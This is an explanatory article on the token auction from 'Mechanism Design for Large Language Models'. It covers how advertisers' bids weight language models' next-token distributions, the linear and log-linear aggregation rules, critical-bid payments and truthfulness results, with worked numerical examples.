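# The token auction of Dütting and co-authors: bidding for influence over text written jointly by language models

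## What is auctioned, and what the auction assumes about advertisers

In a token auction, advertisers bid for influence over a single text, which language models acting on their behalf write together, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This is a problem in mechanism design, the branch of economics and computer science that seeks rules under which self-interested participants reach a good joint outcome. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) starts with a fictitious airline, Maui Airlines, and a fictitious hotel, Stingray Resort, that both want to advertise Hawaiian holidays in the same space. The simplest auction would give the space to the higher bidder, who could publish anything it liked, but a language model can also write one advertisement for both. The paper's sample begins "Fly to paradise with Maui Airlines and experience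 the magic of Hawaii" and goes on to name the resort. The auction must determine how prominent each advertiser is in the text and how much each pays.

The five authors posted the paper in October 2023. Four were at Google Research, and the fifth, Haifeng Xu, was at the University of Chicago and visiting Google. The paper won the Best Paper Award at the 2024 Web Conference (WWW), out of 2,008 submissions, according to UChicago CS's *Haifeng Xu wins best paper award at leading AI conference*. Two of the five later explained the design on Google's research blog, in *Mechanism design for large language models* (Duetting and Zuo, 2025). They note in a footnote that their scenarios are purely hypothetical and announce no change to Google Ads. Google does sell ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, but these are labeled sponsored listings shown alongside the generated answer, according to Sood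 (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*.

### How a language model writes

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that might come next. In the blog's example, after "Mechanism Design for" the model might give "Large" a probability of 0.8 and "Generative" 0.2. Software draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end.

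Language models often write worse when the software forces a deterministic choice instead of drawing the next token at random, so an auction that combines several models should also produce a probability distribution and leave the final choice to chance. The process is also stateless, meaning that only the text passes from one step to the next. An auctioneer can step in after the models have computed their probabilities and before the draw, then do the same at the next token without keeping any record other than the text.

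### Second prices and the VCG mechanism

The token auction's payments borrow from the auction that William Vickrey analysed in 1961, in which bidders submit sealed bids for one item and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. In Ausubel and Milgrom's example, from *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, the winner bids 10, the best losing bid is 8, and the winner pays 8. If the item is worth 10 to this bidder, bidding 7 would lose an item available at 8, and with it a gain of 2. Bidding 12 would change the result only if a rival had bid between 10 and 12, and the bidder would then pay more than the item is worth. The winner's bid doesn't affect the price, so there is no reason to bid below the item's value. Economists call a mechanism truthful, or dominant-strategy, when an honest report is a best choice whatever the others report. Ties aside, the price is also the lowest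 bid with which the winner would still have won. This is called the critical bid, and the same definition of the price carries over to tokens.

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which joins Vickrey's idea to work by Clarke (1971) and Groves (1973), extends the principle from one item to any set of possible outcomes. Every participant reports what each outcome is worth to it. The mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total reported value and charges each participant the loss its presence causes the others. Suppose the airline and the resort could choose among three finished advertisements:

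| Advertisement | Worth to the airline | Worth to the resort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline only | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Resort only | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Both | 7 | 6 | 13 |

VCG picks the joint advertisement. Without the airline, the resort would have had its own advertisement, worth 8 to it. The joint one is worth 6 to it, so the airline pays the difference, 2. Without the resort, the airline would have had an advertisement worth 10 to it instead of 7, so the resort pays 3. The airline's net gain is 7 − 2 = 5. If the airline exaggerated and reported a value of 14 for the airline-only text, it would get that text but pay the 8 that the resort lost, for a net gain of 10 − 8 = 2.

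A participant cannot gain by misreporting its values, because its net gain equals its own true value for the chosen outcome, plus the others' reported values for that outcome, minus an amount that its own report cannot affect. The participant therefore wants the mechanism to maximise its true value plus the others' reports, and an honest report makes the mechanism do exactly that. Vickrey's auction is the special case with one item. Varian and Harris (2014) report in *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* that Facebook was using the VCG mechanism and that Google had introduced something close to it in late 2012 for ads matched to the text of a web page.

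### One round of the token auction

At the start, every advertiser makes a language model available and submits a bid, which is a single nonnegative number. The bid stays fixed while the text grows. (The original theory admits only rational numbers, for a technical reason; Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, extend it to real ones.)

Each round then begins with the auctioneer feeding the text so far to every advertiser's model. Each model returns its probabilities for the next token, and those from advertiser i's model are called i's *preferred distribution*, p_i. A fixed formula, the *aggregation function* q, combines all the bids and preferred distributions into one distribution. The auctioneer draws a token from that distribution and appends it to the text. A payment rule modelled on the second-price auction sets what each advertiser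 owes, which can depend on the bids, the preferred distributions and the token drawn. The models would have to compute their next-token probabilities anyway, so combining them requires no extra model calls, each of which takes a lot of computation.

A small example will serve from here on. There are only two possible tokens, A and B. Advertiser 1 has the preferred distribution (0.8, 0.2), meaning probability 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and bids 3. Advertiser 2 has the preferred distribution (0.2, 0.8) and bids 1. If advertiser 1 is the airline and advertiser 2 the resort, A might be "fly" and B "stay". One possible aggregation function is the average of the preferred distributions with the bids as weights, a choice that has a justification in the way developers train language models. It gives

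- token A: (3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) / 4 = 0.65
- token B: (3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) / 4 = 0.35

so the auctioneer draws from (0.65, 0.35). Advertiser 1 has three quarters of the total bid and has pulled the result three quarters of the way from its rival's distribution to its own. Chance can still produce B in this round, and does so about one time in three.

The same arithmetic works for any number of bidders. Duetting and Zuo give an example with three models whose probabilities for "Large" and "Generative" are (0.8, 0.2), (1, 0) and (0, 1). With bids of 1, 2 and 2, the weighted average is (0.56, 0.44).

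### Which distributions an advertiser prefers

Whether (0.65, 0.35) is a good result for advertiser 1 depends on what advertiser 1 wants, and a language model gives only partial information about that. It supplies one distribution, the preferred one, and no score for any other. Dütting and colleagues fill the gap with as weak an assumption as they can. Let q and q′ be two distributions that the auction might produce. Advertiser i *robustly prefers* q to q′ if, for every token t, both of these conditions hold:

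|q(t) − p_i(t)| ≤ |q′(t) − p_i(t)|

(q(t) − p_i(t)) × (q′(t) − p_i(t)) ≥ 0

The first condition requires q to be at least as close as q′ to the preferred probability of every token. The second requires that q and q′ not fall on opposite sides of that probability, so if q′ gives a token too much probability, q must not give it too little.

The paper gives the example of an advertiser with p = (0.6, 0.4). Both (0.7, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.2) give the first token too much probability and the second too little, but the advertiser prefers (0.7, 0.3) because it misses by 0.1 on each token rather than 0.2. The definition does not rank (0.5, 0.5) against (0.8, 0.2). The even split is closer to p, but it gives too little probability to the first token, which the advertiser's model favours, while (0.8, 0.2) gives it too much. With more tokens, there are more ways for a pair to be unranked. If p = (0.5, 0.3,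 0.2), the distributions (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) both take 0.1 from the first token and differ only in which other token receives it. They are unranked because neither is at least as close to p on every token.

The gaps cause no problem in the running example. Every weighted average of (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) gives token A a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, so all the possible results lie on the same side of each advertiser's preferred distribution. For example, advertiser 1 prefers (0.65, 0.35) to the (0.5, 0.5) that equal bids would give, and advertiser 2 has the opposite preference.

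The assumption is weak, but it does treat the preferred distribution as a true optimum, so an advertiser with p = (0.6, 0.4) must be worse off at (0.8, 0.2) than at (0.7, 0.3). An airline that wants its name in the text as often as possible might prefer (0.8, 0.2). The paper leaves (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2) unranked because extra probability on the favoured token may be welcome, and that reason seems to favour (0.8, 0.2) over (0.7, 0.3) as well. The ranking can also place (0.65, 0.35) above (0.5, 0.5) for advertiser 1 without specifying how much the improvement is worth in money.

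### Why the auctioneer asks for one number

VCG would need those amounts. In the table above, each advertiser had to report three values because there were three possible texts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of twenty tokens. Auctioning one token at a time makes the problem smaller but doesn't remove it. The outcome of each round is a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, and an advertiser making a full report would have to give a value for every such distribution.

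Dütting and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect advertisers to put a value on every possible distribution over words. In a classic auction, a bidder can reasonably say what an item or set of items is worth, but few advertisers could say what a shift of 0.01 in probability from one word to another is worth. Their language models can't supply these values either. Training teaches a model to produce its most likely continuations, and valuing every alternative distribution is a strictly harder task, which is perhaps beyond the technology and would probably take a lot of computation. The auction therefore uses what is readily available. The advertiser's model indicates how the advertiser would like to change the text, and the bid sets how strongly the model influences it.

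The paper gives another argument for working token by token, even though advertisers presumably care about the finished advertisement rather than single words. It says that existing language models "do not reason about full pieces of text, nor do they plan ahead", so a model represents what its advertiser wants as preferences over the next token. That was a common view in 2023, but later experiments contradict it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes work by Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which represented candidate rhyme words such as "rabbit" and "habit" before it wrote the line leading up to them. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports implicit planning in 23 open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives more mixed evidence, since the larger Qwen-3 models represented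 the coming rhyme in advance, but there was no strong sign that this affected the words leading up to it.

The auction runs just as well on models that plan ahead, since they too produce one next-token distribution at a time. But a planning model's probability for a token can depend on the tokens it plans to produce later. If the airline's model gives "fly" a high probability because it plans to end the sentence with the airline's name, then "fly" is valuable to the airline only if the later tokens complete that plan, and the resort's model also influences those tokens. An auction that handles each token separately cannot account for this.

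### Honest models, strategic bids

The theory assumes that the auctioneer knows every advertiser's true language model. An advertiser may choose any bid, and the incentive results cover only that choice, so they do not protect against an advertiser that supplies a model with doctored probabilities.

Dütting and colleagues defend this on practical grounds. Because the inner workings of language models are opaque, they consider it implausible, or at least impractical, for an advertiser to distort its token probabilities at some step to steer the finished text towards something it prefers. Dütting and Zuo repeat the point in 2025, calling honest reporting "a realistic assumption" because language models encode preferences in a compact and non-obvious way.

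The defence is reasonable if an advertiser would have to alter the numbers by hand at every token, but weaker if it can alter the model's instructions. In the paper's demonstration, the researchers used a custom version of Google's Bard with a different short prompt for each advertiser, rather than separately trained models. Each prompt asked for a one-sentence ad for a flight or a hotel stay. An advertiser could rewrite such a prompt to promote its brand more strongly than it really wants, expecting the averaging to dilute the effect, and would not need to understand how the model works. Not all later designs rely on the assumption. *Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats what advertisers report at each token as a strategic choice.

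## How the bids combine the models

Because advertisers choose their own bids, the aggregation function and the payments must be compatible. Dütting and colleagues set two requirements for any reasonable combination of them. Both apply to a single token and treat the advertisers' preferred distributions as fixed.

*Payment monotonicity* means that an advertiser pays more exactly when it gets a better distribution. Fix the rivals' bids, and let q(b) be the distribution that results when advertiser i bids b. Let z(b) be i's expected payment, averaged over the tokens that chance may produce. Then for any two bids b and b′,

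z(b) ≥ z(b′) if and only if advertiser i weakly prefers q(b) to q(b′).

Without this property, some bid could buy a better distribution for less money, and advertisers would go looking for it.

*Consistent aggregation* means that rivals' bids cannot reverse how an advertiser ranks its own possible bids. If b gives advertiser i a strictly better distribution than b′ against some set of rival bids, it must give one at least as good against every other set. In the running example, a bid of 3 gives advertiser 1 the distribution (0.65, 0.35), and a bid of 1 gives it (0.5, 0.5). If advertiser 2 raises its bid from 1 to 3, these become (0.5, 0.5) and (0.35, 0.65). Both are worse for advertiser 1 than before, but the bid of 3 still gives the better one. An auctioneer who ignored any bid more than twice as high as the rival's would violate consistency, because advertiser 1 would do better bidding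 3 than 1 against a rival bid of 2, but worse against a rival bid of 1.

### Why higher bids can always be better bids

An auction can meet both requirements even if higher bids win less influence. For example, an auctioneer could weight each advertiser by 1/(1 + bid), so that a bid of 0 bought the most influence and cost the most. This is an ordinary auction with the bids relabeled. If everyone writes 1/(1 + b) in place of b, the higher number wins more influence again.

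Theorem 3.5 generalises this example. Any mechanism with consistent aggregation and payment monotonicity is strategically equivalent to one with *monotone aggregation*, in which raising a bid, with all else fixed, always gives a distribution that the bidder weakly prefers. Two mechanisms are strategically equivalent if one can relabel each advertiser's bids so that the second produces the same distributions and payments as the first. A designer who accepts the two requirements can therefore consider only monotone rules.

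The proof has three steps.

1. **Payments force a complete ranking.** Payments are numbers, so of any two payments one is at least as high as the other. By payment monotonicity, the advertiser must weakly prefer the distribution that costs at least as much. It can therefore rank every pair of distributions that its bids can reach. This is a real restriction, since robust preferences leave many pairs unranked. If an advertiser with p = (0.6, 0.4) could reach both (0.5, 0.5) and (0.8, 0.2), no payment rule would be monotone.
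2. **Consistency makes the ranking the same against all rivals.** Place bid b above b′ if it does strictly better against at least one set of rival bids. By consistency, b′ never does strictly better against another set, so the order contains no contradictions. If neither bid ever does strictly better, the two always lead to the same distribution and count as tied.
3. **The bids get new labels in that order.** Give each bid a number, with higher numbers for better bids and equal numbers for ties. The new mechanism treats each number as the old one treated the bid behind it, and is monotone by construction. It remains to fill in results for numbers that no old bid received, which is possible without breaking monotonicity.

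The new labels may depend on the preferred distributions, which change at every token, but an advertiser's bid stays fixed for the whole text. So the theorem establishes equivalence for one token at a time, and Dütting and colleagues present their results the same way on Google's blog.

### From rational to real bids

The original theory admits only rational bids because of the third step. The rational numbers can be arranged in a sequence and labelled one by one. The first bid in the sequence gets the label 1. Each later bid gets the same label as an earlier bid if the two are tied. Otherwise, it gets a number between the labels of the worse earlier bids and those of the better ones. Such a number always exists, because another rational number lies between any two.

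The real numbers cannot be listed in a sequence, and some complete rankings of uncountable sets cannot be represented by numerical labels. The standard example is dictionary order on pairs of real numbers, which ranks pairs by their first numbers and uses the second only to break ties. Each first number would need its own interval of labels, and there are too many first numbers for that. The restriction does not matter in practice, since an amount in cents is rational.

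Song Zuo, one of the auction's five authors, and David Woodruff tried to remove it for a chapter of the collection by Woodruff and colleagues. They gave the original paper to an internal version of Gemini Deep Think, Google's reasoning model, and asked it to extend Theorem 3.5 to real bids. The first proofs were rough. Zuo and Woodruff then had the model review its own drafts and stepped in mainly to correct the reviews, which were sometimes misleading or mathematically suspect. The model wrote all the technical material, with suggestions and minor corrections from the two researchers.

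The new argument looks for order among the outcomes instead of the bids. It assumes a finite vocabulary and three further conditions:

- preferences are continuous, so a ranking that holds all along a converging series of distributions also holds in the limit
- no advertiser is indifferent between two different distributions
- the aggregation function is measurable, a mild technical condition that permits sudden jumps

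Under the first condition, a theorem of Gérard Debreu gives a numerical score to each distribution that an advertiser can reach. The proof fixes a set of rival bids and labels each of the advertiser's bids with the score of the distribution it produces against them.

This labelling step has a gap. The proof allows any reference bids, but if they are all zero and the auction averages the preferred distributions, every positive bid gives a lone bidder its preferred distribution. These bids therefore all receive the same label, although they lead to different distributions against a rival bid of 1. A positive reference bid fixes this case, but for some auctions no reference works. For example, let each bid of advertiser 1 encode a pair of numbers (x, y), with y between 0 and 1, and let advertiser 2 bid c. The auction uses advertiser 1's preferred distribution if x is above c, advertiser 2's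 if x is below c, and an average that gives advertiser 1 weight y if x equals c. With payments that rise with each advertiser's weight, this auction satisfies both requirements and all the assumptions. But advertiser 1's bids are ordered first by x and then by y, so no relabelling with real numbers can make the auction monotone. The extension needs a further condition, for example that one set of rival bids distinguishes all the bids that ever lead to different distributions.

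Zuo and Woodruff stress the ban on indifference as a limitation. Robust preferences satisfy this condition, but developers usually express what a language model should do as a loss function, and a continuous loss function gives many distributions the same loss. With KL divergence, the usual loss function, an advertiser whose preferred distribution is (0.5, 0.5) is indifferent between (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). Breaking such ties in dictionary order would violate the continuity condition, and the chapter leaves the problem open.

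### The linear rule

Monotonicity narrows the choice of aggregation function without settling it. Dütting and colleagues settle it by analogy with training. They look for the distribution q that minimises the advertisers' total loss, weighted by their bids, and measure each loss with KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) ln( p(t)/q(t) ), summed over all tokens t.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. For (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5), it is 0.193 in that order and 0.223 in the reverse order. Each order leads to a different rule for combining the models.

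In the first stage of training, developers adjust a model to minimise the KL divergence from the data to the model's probabilities. If each advertiser's model came from its own dataset, the auctioneer could pool the datasets in proportion to the bids and train a new model on the result. In the running example, the pool might hold 300 examples from advertiser 1, of which 240 have A as the next token, and 100 from advertiser 2, of which 20 do. A model trained perfectly on this pool would give A a probability of 260/400 = 0.65.

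The algebra gives the same answer. The auctioneer minimises Σ bᵢ KL(pᵢ‖q). Leaving out the terms that do not contain q, this is

−Σ ( Σ bᵢ pᵢ(t) ) ln q(t),

where the outer sum runs over tokens and the inner one over advertisers. For the example it comes to −2.6 ln q(A) − 1.4 ln q(B). The minimum is where q is proportional to the inner sums, which gives (2.6/4, 1.4/4) = (0.65, 0.35). This is the *linear rule*, the bid-weighted average of the preferred distributions.

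The rule is monotone because a higher bid moves q along a straight line towards the bidder's preferred distribution. Let r be the bid-weighted average of the rivals' distributions and s the bidder's share of all bids. Then for every token

q(t) − pᵢ(t) = (1 − s) × (r(t) − pᵢ(t)).

Raising the bid raises s, so all the gaps shrink in the same proportion and none changes sign. Those are the two conditions for a robust preference. If advertiser 1 raises its bid from 3 to 5, the result moves from (0.65, 0.35) to (0.7, 0.3), and its gap on each token falls from 0.15 to 0.1.

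Sampling a token under the linear rule also takes little computation, because the auctioneer can pick one advertiser at random, with probabilities proportional to the bids, and draw the token from that advertiser's model alone. Calculating second-price payments still requires all the models. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, describe such averaging as a random dictatorship.

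### The log-linear rule

A later stage of training uses reinforcement learning. Developers assign a reward to each possible continuation and adjust the model to earn high rewards without moving far from its starting point f₀. KL divergence measures the movement, this time from the new model to the old one. The best distribution is proportional to f₀(t) × exp(r(t)/β), where r is the reward and β sets the penalty for moving away from f₀.

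Imagine now that all the advertisers start from the same model and differ only in their rewards, and that the auctioneer trains one model on the bid-weighted average of the rewards. Rewards enter the formula as exponents, so averaging rewards means averaging the logarithms of the models' probabilities:

ln q(t) = ( Σ bᵢ ln pᵢ(t) ) / ( Σ bᵢ ) + C,

where the constant C makes the probabilities sum to one. This *log-linear rule* is also the minimiser of Σ bᵢ KL(q‖pᵢ), which has the two distributions in the opposite order. In the running example it makes A exactly twice as likely as B, so the result is (0.667, 0.333), close to the linear rule's (0.65, 0.35).

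Both rules are older than language models. Statisticians use them to combine expert opinions, and *A Kullback-Leibler View of Linear and Log-Linear Pools* had already derived both from the asymmetry of KL divergence. The auction adds the link to stages of training and the use of bids as weights.

The linear and log-linear rules can behave very differently when there are more than two possible tokens. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, compare averaging probabilities, as the linear rule does, to a logical "or", and multiplying them, as the log-linear rule does, to a logical "and". Suppose the next token can be the airline's name, the resort's name or "Hawaii". The airline's model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.001 and 0.499, the resort's model gives them 0.001, 0.5 and 0.499, and the bids are equal. The linear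 rule gives each name a probability of about 0.25. The log-linear rule gives each name 0.04 and "Hawaii" 0.92. If one model gave a token zero probability, the log-linear rule would also give it zero, even if that model's advertiser had made a tiny bid.

The log-linear rule's tendency to favor agreement also makes it non-monotone. In the paper's counterexample, advertiser 1 prefers the token probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and advertiser 2 prefers (0.5, 0.1, 0.4). At equal bids, the rule takes the square root of the product of the two probabilities for each token, which gives 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. Dividing these by their sum, 0.9, gives (5/9, 2/9, 2/9). The table holds advertiser 2's bid at 1.

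| Advertiser 1's bid | Linear rule | Log-linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | (0.556, 0.222, 0.222) |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.325, 0.175) | (0.541, 0.306, 0.153) |
| Very high | close to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | close to (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) |

Both advertisers want the first token to have a probability of 0.5, which it has when advertiser 1 bids zero. Under the log-linear rule, a bid of 1 moves the other two probabilities closer to what advertiser 1 wants but raises the first to 0.556, so robust preferences cannot rank the two results. The first step of the proof above then implies that no payment rule can be monotone, and relabelling the bids doesn't help.

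Dütting and colleagues still consider the log-linear rule reasonable for advertisers whose preferences follow the KL divergence used in reinforcement learning. Such advertisers never increase their loss by bidding more, because the rule minimises a weighted sum of losses and a higher bid gives their own loss more weight. In the counterexample, advertiser 1's loss falls from 0.416 to 0.105 as its bid rises from 0 to 1.

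Other criteria do not clearly favour either rule. Razafindralambo and colleagues prove that, with equal weights, both rules assign any observed outcome a log-probability at least as high as the individual models assign it on average. Lee and colleagues give an argument for the log-linear rule. They measure an agent's welfare by the expected logarithm of the probability that its own distribution assigns to the outcome. Compared with each agent acting on its own distribution, the linear rule can never benefit some agents without harming others, but the log-linear rule can benefit all of them if there are at least three outcomes. However, by this measure an agent is best off when its most probable token always comes up, which conflicts with robust preferences. For advertisers with robust preferences, only the linear rule is monotone.

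### The Bard demonstration

In the 2023 paper, the researchers tested both rules on a custom version of Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, which gave them access to the token probabilities. The advertisers were Alpha Airlines and Beta Resort, invented names that should keep the model from repeating existing advertisements. Each prompt first described the model as an expert in texts that naturally combine two ads, then requested an ad for one brand. The prompts therefore encouraged joint ads before any averaging.

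The researchers varied the airline's share of the total bid over nine values from 1 to 0 and printed one text for each value under each rule. Under the linear rule, the text named both brands at every tested share from 0.75 to 0.4. Under the log-linear rule, it named both only at 0.5 and 0.45, naming only the airline at higher shares and only the resort at lower ones. At 0.75, which is advertiser 1's share in the running example, the linear rule produced one sentence for each brand. Several texts contained invented offers, such as 20% off all flights or a fourth night free, though the prompts mentioned no prices.

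A second test pitted Beta Resort against a competitor, Gamma Hotel, to see whether the models would avoid advertising both. No text named both brands, but the linear rule produced ads for two names that weren't bidders: "Gamma Resort" when the bids were equal, and "Beta Hotel" when Gamma's share of the bids was 0.45. This can happen under the linear rule because one model can supply the first word of a name and the other the second. Dütting and colleagues expect further training on the task to fix the problem.

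They also report that the text switches from Gamma to Beta at a share between 0.5 and 0.45 under both rules. The log-linear texts fit this description, but the linear text at 0.4 still advertises Gamma Hotel, and Beta Resort first appears under its correct name at 0.25. Each setting has only one randomly generated text, so even the thresholds that look clear could shift in another run.

The demonstration shows that averaging two models' probabilities at each token can produce readable advertisements. Its tables contain only sample texts, without payments, bidding behaviour or quality scores, so it did not test the auction as a market. Liu and colleagues' 2026 design also draws each token from a weighted mixture of advertisers' models. They did measure revenue, advertiser value and response quality, in simulations that used real search queries and values predicted by a model.

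## What each advertiser pays

The winner of a Vickrey auction pays its critical bid, the lowest bid that would still have won, but a token auction has no single bid at which an advertiser starts to win. In the running example, the probability of token A rises smoothly from 0.5 to 0.65 as advertiser 1 raises its bid from 1 to 3. Dütting and colleagues recover a critical bid by fixing the random number, called the seed, that the auctioneer draws to choose the token. With the seed fixed, every possible bid leads to one definite token, and the critical bid is the one at which the token changes.

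### Under-represented and over-represented tokens

The method begins with the token probabilities that would result if the advertiser bid zero and its rivals kept their bids. A token is *under-represented* if its probability would then be no higher than the advertiser prefers, and *over-represented* if it would be higher. If advertiser 1 bids zero, the auctioneer draws from advertiser 2's distribution, (0.2, 0.8). Advertiser 1 prefers (0.8, 0.2), so token A is under-represented and token B is over-represented. For advertiser 2, the labels are reversed.

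Under a monotone rule, such as the linear one, these labels do not change with the bid. A higher bid cannot move any token's probability away from or past the preferred level, so under-represented tokens can only gain probability and over-represented tokens can only lose it. The paper also proves that any rule that always moves probability in this way is monotone.

### Drawing a token with a fixed seed

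With two tokens, the procedure for advertiser 1 is short.

1. Draw a seed r between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely.
2. Work out the probability of the over-represented token B for any bid b. Against a rival bid of 1, it is (0.2b + 0.8)/(b + 1), which falls from 0.8 at a bid of zero towards 0.2 at very high bids.
3. Choose B if this probability exceeds r at the actual bid, and A otherwise.
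4. If the choice is A but a bid of zero would have led to B, charge advertiser 1 the bid at which the token switched. Otherwise charge nothing.

For a seed r between 0.2 and 0.8, the token switches from B to A when advertiser 1's bid reaches (0.8 − r)/(r − 0.2). With r = 0.5 this threshold is 1, so advertiser 1, who bids 3, gets token A and pays 1. With r = 0.3 the threshold is 5, so the token is B and advertiser 1 pays nothing. With r = 0.9 the token is A even if advertiser 1 bids zero, so advertiser 1 gets it free.

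The same seed works for advertiser 2, whose bid pushes the token from A towards B. The table shows both payments at bids of 3 and 1.

| Seed | Token | Advertiser 1 pays | Advertiser 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | B | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | A | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | A | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | A | 0 | 0 |

The auction is "second-price" in the sense that the price is a critical bid, which need not equal the second-highest bid. At r = 0.4, advertiser 1 pays 2 although its only rival bid 1. It never pays more than its own bid of 3. Over all seeds, it gets A and pays for it 45% of the time, gets A for free 20% of the time, and gets B for free 35% of the time.

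With more than two tokens, the auctioneer must choose carefully how to turn the seed into a token. The usual method lays segments end to end from 0 to 1, one per token with length equal to its probability, and picks the token whose segment contains the seed. Suppose an advertiser prefers the probabilities (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) for tokens X, Y and Z, and a rival bidding 1 prefers (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Under the linear rule with a seed of 0.3, the token is X at low bids, changes to Y when the advertiser bids 0.5, and changes to Z when it bids 5. X and Y are both more likely than the advertiser wants, so the change from X to Y is not a clear gain for it, and there is no single critical bid.

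*Stable sampling* rules this out by requiring that, for every seed, raising the bid can change the token at most once, and only from an over-represented token to an under-represented one. Dütting and colleagues prove that any monotone rule allows stable sampling, for one advertiser at a time, if the seed consists of two random numbers. The first serves as r above and determines which of the two groups the token comes from. The second picks a token within that group, with weights that depend on how fast each token is gaining or losing probability at the bid where the switch occurs. In the example, X and Y lose probability equally fast, so the second number picks either with equal probability. If the first number is 0.5, the advertiser gets X or Y, depending on the second number, with any bid below 1, and Z with any bid of 1 or more.

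The original proof requires probabilities that change smoothly with the bid. When Zuo and Woodruff had Gemini extend the theory to real-valued bids, the model also extended this theorem without being asked. The new version, in the collection by Woodruff and colleagues, allows the probabilities to jump, provided that each jump takes effect at the bid where it occurs and not just above it. It shows that a stable scheme exists but does not immediately give an efficient algorithm, since the weights within each group may differ from one switching bid to the next. The chapter suggests estimating the weights on a fine grid of bids. The linear rule doesn't need this estimation because it shrinks all the gaps in the same proportion, so the weights for tokens that change are the same at every bid.

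### The average payment

For any one seed, the payment equals the length of the range of bids that would have been too low. An advertiser with a critical bid of 1 would have missed the token with any bid between 0 and 1, and it pays 1. To average over seeds, take each bid b′ below the actual bid bᵢ and find the probability that bᵢ gets an under-represented token while b′ does not. This is Q(bᵢ) − Q(b′), where Q is the total probability of the under-represented tokens. Adding up over all lower bids gives

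zᵢ(bᵢ) = bᵢ Q(bᵢ) − ∫₀^{bᵢ} Q(b′) db′.

The result is the same for every stable sampling scheme. It can also be written in terms of the distance between the auction's distribution and the advertiser's preferred one. Let ‖q − pᵢ‖₁ be the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, token by token. Half of this sum is the *total variation distance* (TV), which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Because a higher bid moves probability only from over-represented to under-represented tokens, and never past the preferred levels, the distance falls by exactly as much as Q rises. Hence

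zᵢ(bᵢ) = ½ ∫₀^{bᵢ} [ ‖q(b′) − pᵢ‖₁ − ‖q(bᵢ) − pᵢ‖₁ ] db′.

The July 2024 version of the paper prints the two distances in the opposite order. Since the distance shrinks as the bid grows, that order makes payments negative, so the auctioneer would pay the advertisers. The error is in the last line of the proof, where the paper converts Q into distances. The line before it and the rule of charging critical bids are both correct. In their collection, Woodruff and colleagues point out the sign error and derive the formula in the order given here.

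For two advertisers under the linear rule, the integral has a simple solution. If advertiser 1 bids b′, the distance from the result to its preferred distribution is the rival's share of the bids times the distance between the two preferred distributions, or TV(p₁, p₂) × b₂/(b′ + b₂). Integrating this from 0 to b₁ gives a logarithm, and subtracting b₁ times the distance at the actual bid gives

z₁ = b₂ × TV(p₁, p₂) × [ ln(1 + b₁/b₂) − b₁/(b₁ + b₂) ].

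In the running example, the preferred distributions are 0.6 apart, so advertiser 1 pays 0.6 × (ln 4 − 0.75) ≈ 0.382 per token on average. Advertiser 2 pays about 0.068, by the same formula with the roles exchanged. With several rivals, b₂ becomes the sum of their bids and p₂ becomes the average of their preferred distributions, weighted by bid.

The formula multiplies by the disagreement between the two models, so an advertiser pays nothing for a token to which its model and its rival's give the same probability. Two models writing about Hawaii probably agree closely on many small connecting words. If so, advertisers pay mostly for the tokens that could turn the text towards one brand or the other. The size of the vocabulary does not appear in the formula.

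An advertiser's average payment keeps rising with its own bid, unlike the price in a Vickrey auction. In the next table, advertiser 2's bid is fixed at 1.

| Advertiser 1's bid | Probability of A | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.116 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.382 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.575 |
| 10 | 0.745 | 0.893 |

By bidding more, advertiser 1 wins additional seeds, which have higher critical bids, but it pays the same for any token it would have won anyway. Raising its bid from 3 to 5 adds 0.05 to the probability of A and 0.193 to the average payment, or about 3.9 per unit of probability.

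### When an honest bid is the best bid

That rate suggests when an advertiser should bid its true value. Suppose a perfect match with its preferred distribution pᵢ is worth v to an advertiser, and the value falls in proportion to the distance, so the result q is worth v × (1 − TV(q, pᵢ)). Each unit of probability that moves to a token under-represented relative to pᵢ is then worth v. Raising the bid slightly above b gains a little more probability at a price of b per unit, so the advertiser should keep raising it until b reaches v. Rivals' bids affect how much probability is available at each price but not this stopping point, so bidding v is a dominant strategy.

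The token auction's payment formula is a case of a theorem Roger Myerson published in 1981. Brown University's *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025) states and proves the theorem for auctions in which a bidder's value is a single private number v times an allocation x, such as the chance of getting an item. Honest bidding is a dominant strategy if and only if x never falls as the bid rises and the payment equals the bid times x, minus the area under x from a bid of zero to the actual bid, plus a constant. Setting x = 1 − TV(q, pᵢ), with no payment for a bid of zero, gives the token auction's formula.

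In the example, if v = 3, advertiser 1's net gain is 2.17 with an honest bid of 3, compared with 1.98 with a bid of 1 and 2.12 with a bid of 5.

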